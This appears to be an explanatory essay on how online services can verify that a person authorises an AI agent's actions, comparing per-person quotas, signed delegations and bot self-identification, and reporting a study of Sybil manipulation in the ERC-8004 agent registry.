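Suppose Maria's AI agent tries to buy her a concert ticket. A shop that accepts only human buyers would turn her away, though she is a real customer. It needs to know whether a person is responsible for the purchase and whether that person has already bought their allotted ticket. An agent can provide this information in three main ways.

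In the simplest arrangement, an agent uses its owner's quota. Porcelli handles delegation this way in the Clear Human Web, where sites can't distinguish Maria from a program using her tokens. If a site allows three visits a month, Maria and her ten agents share those three. If an agent fetches pages too fast and the site ends its session, she loses a token. This preserves her anonymity and gives her a reason to supervise her agents. But the site can't tell whether she approved a particular purchase, or whether she has rented her tokens to a stranger.

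Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, is planning a similar limit. Its product, Human Principal, would let a service limit agent traffic per person, however many agents that person runs. World ID is due to be one of the first ways for people to verify themselves. As of April 2026, Okta had opened only a waiting list for the beta.

The second way is a signed delegation. South and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 that, as Porcelli describes it, extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that already let people log in to one site with an account from another. The general idea, with invented details, works like this:

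1. Maria's agent creates a secret key and a matching public one.
2. Maria signs a statement that names the public key and sets the terms: one ticket from this shop, for at most €80, by Friday.
3. The agent sends the statement with its order and signs the order with its secret key.
4. The shop checks both signatures and refuses any order outside the terms.

The shop now has evidence that Maria authorised the purchase, which would help if she later disputed it. It also learns who she is, or at least which key she signs with, so it can link her orders. The terms restrict the agent only in the ways she thought to include, so buying a €70 ticket for the wrong night would not have violated them.

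World's tool for agents, AgentKit, lets a person pass proofs about themselves to an agent, which can present them to another company's platform. The beta was open to developers with a verified World ID, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The ticket shop could use these proofs to check that a unique person stands behind the agent, but it would also need to know what that person had authorised. World and the software company Vercel partly address this by letting developers add a step where the program must wait for a verified human's approval, which the system records. The record shows that someone approved the step, but they may not have read what they were approving.

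The third way is for bots to identify themselves. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, lets a bot sign each request. The site looks up the signer's public key in a directory, learns which company operates the bot and decides whether to admit it. This suits search engines and archives, whose operators want sites to recognise them.

It works less well for personal agents. If OpenAI signed every Dot's requests with one key, the ticket shop would know that a Dot was visiting but not whose it was. The shop could admit all Dots or none, or limit them as a group, but it couldn't hold each customer to one ticket. Porcelli notes that the standard doesn't cover the end user.

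A ticket shop could reasonably combine the first two methods, using a quota to count buyers and a delegation to settle disputes, while admitting search crawlers through Web Bot Auth. On the city forum, a quota ensures that Maria gets one vote whether she or her agent casts it, but the city still has to decide whether residents may let an agent choose how they vote.

### Why agents can't have personhood credentials of their own

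A limit per person works because nobody can easily make another person. Limits on individual agents, each with its own credential, lack this protection because Maria can copy her agent, with its instructions, memory and keys, as easily as any other file. Both copies would pass the same tests, and she could change one slightly so that it looked like a different agent. An issuer could count the credentials it had given out, but it couldn't tell from the count how many people were behind them.

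ERC-8004, a system for registering AI agents on blockchains, doesn't limit how many agents one person can register. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026, and it gives each agent an identity and lets clients post feedback about it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied all of the more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, or 48% of the total there, and the largest created 182. The 1% of owners' wallets with the most agents held 58.5% of Ethereum's agents.

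Only 3% of the registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one live service, so most were not working agents. The figures show that people can create identities for agents cheaply, but they don't measure how many agents are attacking anything.

The feedback is better evidence of manipulation. Faking or ruining an agent's reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. The study flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base for coordinated Sybil behaviour. Without those reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid feedback. Some reviewers may have been flagged wrongly, since the study relied on patterns of activity, but the ratings would be nearly useless even if many were.

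ERC-8004 already forbids owners from rating their own agents, but the rule applies to wallet addresses, and one person can open any number of wallets. If every reviewer had to show a personhood credential, an owner trying to get around the rule would need to recruit other people or rent their credentials, instead of spending a few cents on new wallets. The owner could still run thousands of agents but would count as only one reviewer.

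Someone has to impose such a rule. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations. In the first, a company can control all the agents because it runs them itself. In the second, several companies can agree on rules for a shared marketplace. The third is the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents, and the report lists replicating agent populations among the possible failures. It also identifies agent identity standards as a gap. Until such standards exist, a site that wants to limit agents will have to rely on what it can learn about the people who send them.
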